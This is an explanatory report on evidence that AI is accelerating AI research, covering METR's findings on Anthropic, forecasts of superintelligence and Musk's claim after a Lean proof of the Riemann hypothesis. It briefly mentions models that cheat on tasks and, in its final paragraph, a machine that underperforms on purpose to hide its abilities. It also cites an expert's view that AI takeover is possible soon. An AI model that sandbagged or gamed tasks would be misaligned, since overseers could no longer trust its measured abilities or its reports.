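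Epoch AI's public index, which covers many companies, shows a steadier trend. In September 2026, Epoch estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In April 2026, Epoch's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. But reasoning models drove that acceleration, and developers began releasing them in 2024, so the finding is not evidence of a new acceleration in late 2025.

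Both indices may be right. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's index contains more programming and longer tasks for AI agents, while progress at the top of Epoch's depends more on mathematics. He would watch Anthropic's more closely, because programming matters more to a feedback loop in AI research. Epoch's public index also leaves out models that only their developers can use. A company can also speed up by catching up with its rivals, which would steepen its own trend without changing the trend in the best score. METR mentions this as a possible reason why Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller against other companies' models than against its own past. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced by it.

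### How much faster do the staff work?

AI companies also publish figures on how much of their own work AI does. Anthropic reported that Claude carried out almost none of the company's research from start to finish in early 2026, and about a quarter by August, with people supervising. It also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024.

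Besides writing code, researchers choose questions, plan experiments and interpret results, so eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research. In a note for METR, Kwa (2026) applied several standard economic models to the code figure, and all of them implied that researchers get more than twice as much done. The calculation assumes that new lines of code are as useful and concise as old ones, which is doubtful when AI writes most of the new ones. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree.

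Staff give much higher figures. In October 2026, those using Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The numbers come from interviews and informal Slack polls. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence. People answered with little effort, and a faster employee does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

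People who answer a poll honestly can still be wrong about whether AI helps them at all. METR (2025) found in a randomised trial that software developers took 19% longer over their tasks when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools made them faster. The tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's, so the trial is poor evidence of how AI affects developers' speed now.

"12 times as productive" could mean many things. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter measure called *serial labour acceleration*. A company has a fourfold acceleration if it would be just as happy to keep its AI as to lose it and have every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings, reading and thinking. The essay considers it very unlikely that even the fourfold gain staff reported for an earlier Mythos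 model meets this standard.

### Cotra's inference

Another way to estimate the speed-up in people's work is to start from the speed-up in the models and calculate backwards. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, did this the day after METR published. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. Her reasoning has three steps:

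1. **From models to algorithms.** If training computation keeps growing at its old rate, better algorithms must supply all the acceleration in effective compute. For overall progress to double, they must improve roughly 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3, because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
2. **From algorithms to labour.** Researchers need experiments as well as time. If both matter equally and only labour increases, progress rises with the square root of labour. Two to three times the progress then takes four to nine times the labour.
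3. **From the start of the speed-up to today.** Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping the new pace takes more and more labour. Cotra suggests that the figure may now be about 10.

She observes that this is surprisingly close to the 12 that staff report, while stressing that much higher or lower values are plausible.

The range is very wide because each step magnifies any error in the starting figure. In the table, computation and algorithms used to contribute equally, and human and AI labour is responsible for all the acceleration. It leaves out the third step:

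| Overall speed-up | Speed-up in algorithms | Labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (METR's low figure) | 1.6 | 2.6 times |
| 1.4 (Ord) | 1.8 | 3.2 times |
| 1.9 (AECI) | 2.8 | 7.8 times |
| 2 | 3 | 9 times |
| 3 (METR's high figure) | 5 | 25 times |

If AI is responsible for only 80% of the acceleration at 1.9, the labour figure falls from 7.8 to about 4.

The third step is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research staff and computing power both had to triple every year to keep progress at its old pace. If algorithms are now six months ahead of where they would have been, research effort has to be about 1.7 times higher to make up for the harder ideas. If only labour increases, it has to be three times higher, which would raise Cotra's range of 4–9 to 12–27. At two to three times the old pace, algorithms get six months ahead of the old trend in three to six months.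 A method that can give 3 or 27 would be consistent with many poll results, so its agreement with 12 is weak support for either number.

The second step also assumes that extra labour can partly replace experiments. In the imaginary laboratory with an elasticity of 0.5, extra labour could never more than double research effort, so it could not make algorithms improve three times as fast. If METR is right about both the speed-up and its cause, researchers can probably do more without extra experiments than Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic estimate implies. The finding therefore makes a self-sustaining loop more plausible, even if Cotra's figure of 10 is far from exact.

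### Superintelligence within a year?

Cotra writes in a subtitle that if the acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year. In Rodriguez's example of such compounding, Anthropic has just made two years' worth of progress in one year. Each further two years' worth might take half as long as the last, so six months, then three months, then six weeks.

This is the same kind of series as Solomonoff's. The steps after the first add up to 6 + 3 + 1.5 + ... = 12 months, but such a near date depends almost entirely on the halving. If each step took 20% less time than the last, the next twelve months would bring about 2.6 years' worth of progress at the old rate, and the series would take four years to reach its limit. If the pace stayed at twice the old rate, the next year would bring two years' worth, as the past one did.

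The public data do not show which of these is happening. METR compared the rate of progress before October 2025 with the rate after it, which can show that progress became faster but not that it keeps getting faster. To show that, scores would have to rise faster in 2027 than in 2026. METR does report signs that some growth rates have increased further in recent months, and it sees a significant risk of more acceleration because it found no strong diminishing returns. These findings are a good reason to take compounding seriously, but they do not support a particular rate of compounding.

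Even several years' worth of progress on the AECI might not amount to superintelligence, since the index measures well-specified tasks and most definitions of superintelligence require AI to be better than humans at nearly everything.

Naam took the opposing view in a September article. As Smith summarises it, he made four arguments: that OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of the research process, that research has diminishing returns, that further acceleration would need exponentially more money and computing power, and that progress had not yet accelerated. METR's assessment badly weakens the last argument, at least for Anthropic. METR agrees with Naam that AI does not yet do the research alone, but its assessment suggests that AI can double the pace of progress while people remain in charge. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only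 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026 and now says he was seriously wrong.

Naam's best argument is still diminishing returns, since a doubled pace does not show that the loop can sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a self-sustaining loop needs research effort to rise by about 15% for each ECI point. The staff's estimates of their own productivity doubled between Mythos 5 and the best internal model. If experiments matter as much as labour, that would raise research effort by about 40%, which would be enough only if the newer model were less than about 2.5 points better. Outsiders can't test the unreleased model to find out, and the staff's estimates may be wrong. Naam himself called for better data and noted that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI.

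OpenAI has proposed a measure that does not depend on benchmarks or polls. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, the company published the trend in its models' *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and asked other companies to do the same. Perplexity is hard to compare between companies that use different text, and it leaves out the later training in which models practise tasks. But a company that always used the same text could at least show whether its progress in the earlier stage of training was accelerating.

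### Has Anthropic crossed its own line?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions the company will take as its models improve, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". According to Cotra, the July 2026 version sets two conditions for reaching it. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the cause is automated research rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs. By the time the threshold is reached, Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

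The company's public statements moved towards the threshold over about three months:

| When (2026) | Where | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| August | Public risk report | "less than a factor of 2" |
| September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times |
| By early November | System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| Early November | Share prospectus | "may imminently meet" the threshold |
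| Later | Updated share filing | Threshold crossed |

A system card is the technical document that a company publishes with a new model. The figure of 1.7 is lower than METR's 1.9 because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The August statement is harder to defend. Rodriguez reports that METR got 1.97 when it ran Anthropic's private numbers from that time. That is below Anthropic's own threshold of 2, but readers of the public report could not have known that the company was within 2% of it.

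Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The public number alone does not establish this, since 1.9 is below 2 and the true figure could be much lower. But the policy also counts progress the company expects, and Anthropic knows more than outsiders about its next models. In its later filing, Anthropic relied on both the current pace and those expectations. It said it was evaluating the implications but announced no specific response.

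McCandlish had promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's own analysis of its speed, its position relative to the threshold and new safety measures. On 30 November, after Anthropic had listed its shares, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was deliberately slowing down. *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* (Dima, 2026) reports that each new model will get six extra weeks of adjustment before large-scale training, to help keep it in line with human values. Anthropic also moved more than 100 employees to security, compliance and safeguards. The delay applies until January, when the company will decide whether to extend it.

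At twice the old pace, six weeks of work produces about as much progress as three months did before. The effect of a six-week delay on the feedback loop depends on how Anthropic schedules its work. Its recent internal models finished training a month or two apart, so if each has to wait for the one before, six more weeks could roughly double the time between them. If the company prepares several models at once, they will all arrive six weeks later, but the time between them could stay the same.

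## When is superintelligence forecast, and how would anyone know it had arrived?

Forecasters have predicted dates for superintelligence since the 1960s. Their latest forecasts range from 2027 to the second half of this century, partly because they disagree about the pace of progress and partly because they are predicting different events. In November 2026, Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had already arrived.

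### How the old forecasts have done

In 1965 Good wrote that it was "more probable than not" that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. One miss is weak evidence against such a forecast, since events given a 60% chance should fail to happen four times in ten. However, nothing close to such a machine existed in 2000, which suggests that Good's error was more than bad luck.

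Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He was right that it would not arrive before 2005, and the rest of the forecast remains open until the end of 2030. In the same essay, he expected that within thirty years, by 2023, people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence. That claim is harder to check, because the means could exist before anyone knew how to use them.

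Kurzweil's 2005 book forecasts human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045. The first forecast has a fairly clear test, because Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass a strict Turing test by 2029. In this test, judges hold long text conversations with a computer and with several people, and try to pick out the computer. A computer that passed might still be unable to do the full range of human intellectual work.

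The 2045 date is much harder to check. Kurzweil defined the singularity as a profound and disruptive transformation in human capability, but he based its date on computing power. He estimated that all human brains together perform about 10^26 calculations a second, and expected a thousand dollars to buy that much computing by the mid-2040s. If the world spent a trillion dollars on computing in one year, the new machines would have a billion times the computing power of all human brains. Like de Garis, Kurzweil treated computing power as a measure of intelligence. In 2045 people will be able to look up the price of computing, but they may still disagree about whether a profound transformation has occurred.

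### How long from human level to superintelligence?

Some surveys have included direct questions about the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent questions to 549 people, including conference participants and the most cited authors in AI, and 170 replied. They asked respondents to suppose that machines could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and then to estimate how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of that point, and within thirty.

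The median answers were 10% within two years and 75% within thirty. The most cited authors were more doubtful, with medians of 5% and 50%, though only 29 of them took part. These answers date from the start of the deep-learning boom, so they are mainly of historical interest. The question also used a weaker standard than Bostrom's own definition, because "most professions" covers much less than "virtually all domains".

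According to the Future of Life Institute, 53% of respondents in the 2023 AI Impacts survey thought an intelligence explosion was at least 50% likely. The survey described this as a feedback loop that makes technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years.

This summary overstates the result. Respondents had to suppose that AI was already doing nearly all research and development, then judge whether the argument for an explosion was "broadly correct". Someone could agree with the argument and still think that AI would never take over the research. The 53% also includes people who chose "about even chance", an answer that covered 41% to 60%, so some of them may have thought the argument slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

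### The September 2026 paper

Twenty-two researchers published *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* through a policy programme at Cambridge University on 28 September 2026 (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). They use "intelligence explosion" to mean an acceleration that packs years of AI progress into months or less. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of deep learning, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. All of them wrote in a personal capacity, as Stan (2026) noted in *The window for action may close*.

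The paper gives no date for superintelligence. The closest it comes, according to Stan, is a statement that some tentative extrapolations show AI automating months-long research projects by mid-2028. The group also cites models of what might happen after AI takes over all AI research. Qubit's *Kezelhetetlen intelligenciarobbanásra figyelmeztetnek a világ vezető AI-kutatói* (2026) reports that in these models, progress could become ten times faster within eighteen months. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. If the pace rose by a steady percentage throughout the eighteen months, developers would make nearly six years' worth of progress.

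The obstacles are much the same as those in the growth models. Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026) lists shortages of data and computing power, models that cheat on tasks, and training runs that last three months or more. Training runs that long are difficult to reconcile with a year's progress every five weeks.

The group calls an explosion far from certain, according to *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026). Diario TI's *Un informe analiza los riesgos de que la IA acelere su propio* reports that they describe their evidence as preliminary, mixed and sometimes indirect. But they think the newest systems are probably approaching the turning point, according to Exame.

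Pachocki and Clark can see internal data that outsiders can't, which is a reason to take this judgment seriously. They also have a financial interest in how powerful AI seems. But the paper recommends embedded auditors and a possible speed limit on AI capabilities, and neither would obviously help their companies.

People could sign the paper without committing to an early date. In June, Fortune (2026) quoted Hinton as expecting AI to close the gap with Albert Einstein over the next twenty years, though "maybe not in the next few years". He can think this and still want governments to prepare in case AI advances faster.

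### Forecasts after METR's report

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, regularly updates its forecasts, so its posts show how much one new piece of evidence can move a date. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), published in April, forecasts when the *Automated Coder* will arrive, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028.

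Part of that change came from a revised assumption about what an Automated Coder must be able to do. The group used METR's *time horizon*, which is the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kokotajlo had assumed that an Automated Coder would need to complete three-year tasks 80% of the time, and he lowered this to one year. He also estimated that time horizons were doubling every four months. Dividing the requirement by three removes about 1.6 doublings, so this revision alone brings the date forward by about six months without any change in the models.

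In August the dates barely moved, but the method improved. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) acknowledges that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any does. It prefers to extrapolate *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. It subtracts 1 from the uplift, because an uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, and assumes that the remainder keeps doubling. For example, if engineers work three times as fast with AI, the remainder is 2. If the remainder doubles every six months, they will work five times as fast after six months, nine times after a year and seventeen times after eighteen months.

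METR's report changed the forecasts much more. Five days after it appeared, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a *Superhuman AI Researcher* would probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed development by much. This is a system that a company would choose over the best human researchers in the world if it could not have both. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. According to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, Lifland's median moved from about 2030 to 2027. The group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, so they think the two could arrive only months apart.

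Thezvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and thinks some people are wrong to expect full superintelligence that year. He also reports that Paul Christiano, who argued for a slow takeoff in 2018, now expects very rapid progress soon and thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months.

These forecasts agree partly because they draw on the same evidence. Lifland and colleagues name METR's report as their biggest single source, and METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up of only 1.3. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, but thought these very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions. Anthropic has since announced a deliberate delay, so their condition about slowing down may not hold.

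In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam draws the opposite conclusion from other companies' data. He argues that OpenAI's and Google's records of real work show AI completing much shorter tasks than the benchmarks suggest. Between June and October, the length of tasks that AI completed 80% of the time inside OpenAI grew far more slowly than the AI 2027 scenario or an extension of METR's chart would predict. Naam used little or no Anthropic data because the company had not published enough detail.

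Both sides could be right about the companies they studied. Naam's data come from messy real work, which forecasts of full automation need to account for. But METR found at Anthropic that AI can speed up research without finishing long projects alone. Naam's evidence is therefore stronger against superintelligence in 2027 than against the acceleration of research.

### How much of the disagreement is about definitions?

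The clearest evidence that wording affects forecasts is a 2023 survey by AI Impacts. It asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. It asked others the same question about every occupation, and the 50% date was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The 69-year difference is therefore better evidence of how people answer such questions than of the future of AI.

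The forecasting site Metaculus has two questions about general AI, and in July 2026 its forecasters gave dates about four years apart. One question requires a "weakly general" AI to pass several tests on a computer, such as an exam and a video game. The more demanding question also requires the AI to assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, given suitable robotic hardware.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) used a different standard, under which AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. In April and May, the median expert on its panel gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree such a system existed before 2100. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting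 tournaments) expected it in 2047. Combining the experts' two medians gives only about a 40% chance by 2050.

In May, Jack Clark forecast AI that could train a more powerful successor without human involvement, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. His evidence was mostly benchmark results, and he acknowledged that AI had not yet produced a breakthrough on the scale of the transformer.

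| Forecast (2026 unless stated) | Event | Date or chance |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November | AI that can replace the best AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | AI that can do all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Clark, May | AI that trains a better successor without people | 30% by 2027, about 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Metaculus, July | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
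| Metaculus, July | General AI, including the model car | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 50% by 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, April–May | Better than the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every occupation | 50% by 2116 |

None of these events is superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, although thezvi uses the word for both of the systems that Lifland and colleagues forecast. Lifland requires a larger lead over the best humans. A headline about "superintelligence in 2027" could refer to a machine that does only AI research, or to one that far surpasses everyone at everything.

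However, definitions don't explain the largest disagreement. AI that can do all white-collar work would meet most or all of the Forecasting Research Institute's standard, yet Lifland and colleagues expect it more than twenty years earlier than the institute's experts do. Some of the difference may arise because the experts answered before METR published, and some because most of a panel has to agree, but most of it must come from disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

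Forecasters can also date different consequences of the same system. Thezvi distinguishes three dates: when an AI system exists, when it changes the physical world, and when human decisions can no longer affect the outcome. The first two could be years apart if hospitals and factories adopt AI slowly.

### Musk's claim

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the zeros of the zeta function, except a simple, well-understood set, have a real part of exactly 1/2. The zeros are closely connected with how the prime numbers are distributed.

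Two days later, Musk replied to a post about the proof, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity." El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* reports that he did not say which model he meant or offer specific evidence, though he had credited the proof to superintelligence the day before. In August, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) had already reported that leading AI developers thought they had reached the threshold of the singularity.

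The AI researcher Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that this was "a rather strange kind of superintelligence". NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* quotes his two examples. The first is that nobody has built a "level 5" car, which can drive itself anywhere in all conditions, even though developers have billions of hours of training data and most 17-year-olds learn to drive with 20 hours of practice. The second is that no robot comes close to doing what an eight-year-old can do without training.

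The proof seems sound. Alpöge published it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, confirmed that the code compiles and proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, not an easier one. Several independently written checkers also accepted the proof. No person could check a proof this long by hand, so a machine check is the closest thing to confirmation available for now, according to the Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

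Claude's share of the achievement is less clear. In a note quoted by Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", and that he had not yet mastered the mathematics around the proof. This suggests Claude did the hardest part. But an expert had worked with it for months, so the result doesn't show what Claude could have done alone.

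### Does the claim meet any definition?

The proof is superhuman by any reasonable standard, since mathematicians had been trying to prove the hypothesis for well over a century. On this one problem, Alpöge and Claude outperformed a large community of experts, which is what Genewein and colleagues require of a superintelligence. But one theorem cannot demonstrate breadth, which every definition with a threshold also requires.

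LeCun was right to ask about breadth, but he could have chosen better examples. The definitions from Good and from Morris and colleagues don't require physical skills, so a machine could fail both of LeCun's tasks and still meet them. Some people also pointed out in reply that self-driving cars already carry passengers and that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training, not 20 hours. LeCun's comparison is more useful as a point about learning. If intelligence includes the ability to learn quickly in unfamiliar situations, a system that needs billions of hours of examples has an important weakness.

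AI research is a better counterexample, because it requires no body. Good's ultraintelligent machine would surpass everyone at designing machines. If Claude were such a machine, Anthropic would not need its researchers, but METR found in the same month that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

**Acceleration.** A single proof can't show that progress is speeding up, because it is only one result. METR's finding is more relevant, but a doubled pace at one company is still far slower than years of progress in months. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate also suggests that the feedback loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

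Musk has a better case under the August Axios article's looser definition of the singularity as the moment when machines begin accelerating their own evolution, because AI now speeds up AI research. But engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, so by that definition the singularity arrived long before Claude.

Musk gave no evidence that the future had become harder to foresee. The best evidence may be that Lifland's median forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved by about three years in one autumn. This is weak evidence, because only one forecaster changed his mind about one very uncertain event, and forecasts of such events were unreliable long before there were capable machines.

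### Which tests could anyone carry out?

| Test | Could observation settle it? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| AI beats the best person at every task on an agreed list | Mostly | Choosing the list and marking work that is better than the judges' own |
| AI beats large teams of experts | Partly | Nobody can employ tens of thousands of experts for ten years as a comparison |
| AI is a trillion trillion times more intelligent than a person | No | There is no unit of intelligence |
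| AI progress keeps accelerating without more staff or computers | Yes, in principle | Companies hold the data, and staff and computing power are both growing |
| World output doubles within four years, or within one | Yes | The answer comes only after the growth has happened |
| Careful forecasts become less reliable | Yes, slowly | The questions must be as hard as earlier ones |
| Nobody can predict anything about life after superintelligence | It can only be refuted | One substantial correct forecast would be enough |

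Testing a machine on unsolved problems can partly replace comparing it with a huge team, which is impossible. Many experts have already worked on these problems for years, and nobody can have trained a model on the answers. Solving one would not be enough, but a machine that solved long-standing problems in medicine, engineering and economics as well as mathematics, with little human help, would be a strong candidate for superintelligence.

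Most of those solutions would take much longer to check than the Riemann proof. The Lean community checked it in about a day, but doctors would need trials to find out whether a new treatment works, and an economic policy might take a decade to show its effects. Formal recognition is slow even in mathematics. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, still listed it as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years after that, and general acceptance by mathematicians, so it cannot award the prize before late 2028. By then, the dates of several forecasts in the table above will have passed.

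Researchers could test the modest version of the unpredictability claim with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a forecaster's probabilities and what happened. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event occurs and 0.81 if it does not, while someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Suppose skilled forecasters used to score 0.15 on questions about the next five years and now score 0.25 on equally difficult ones. They would be doing no better than someone who always answers 50%, which would be evidence that the prediction horizon had moved closer, though researchers would have to wait five years for the result.

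Performance tests would probably give the earliest warning, but outsiders might not see the results. Anthropic had three unreleased models when METR studied it, so a company could have a superintelligence for months before the public knew. A machine might also do badly on purpose if it had a reason to hide its abilities, as Yudkowsky expects. Passing a broad set of tests would therefore be much stronger evidence for superintelligence than failing them would be against it.
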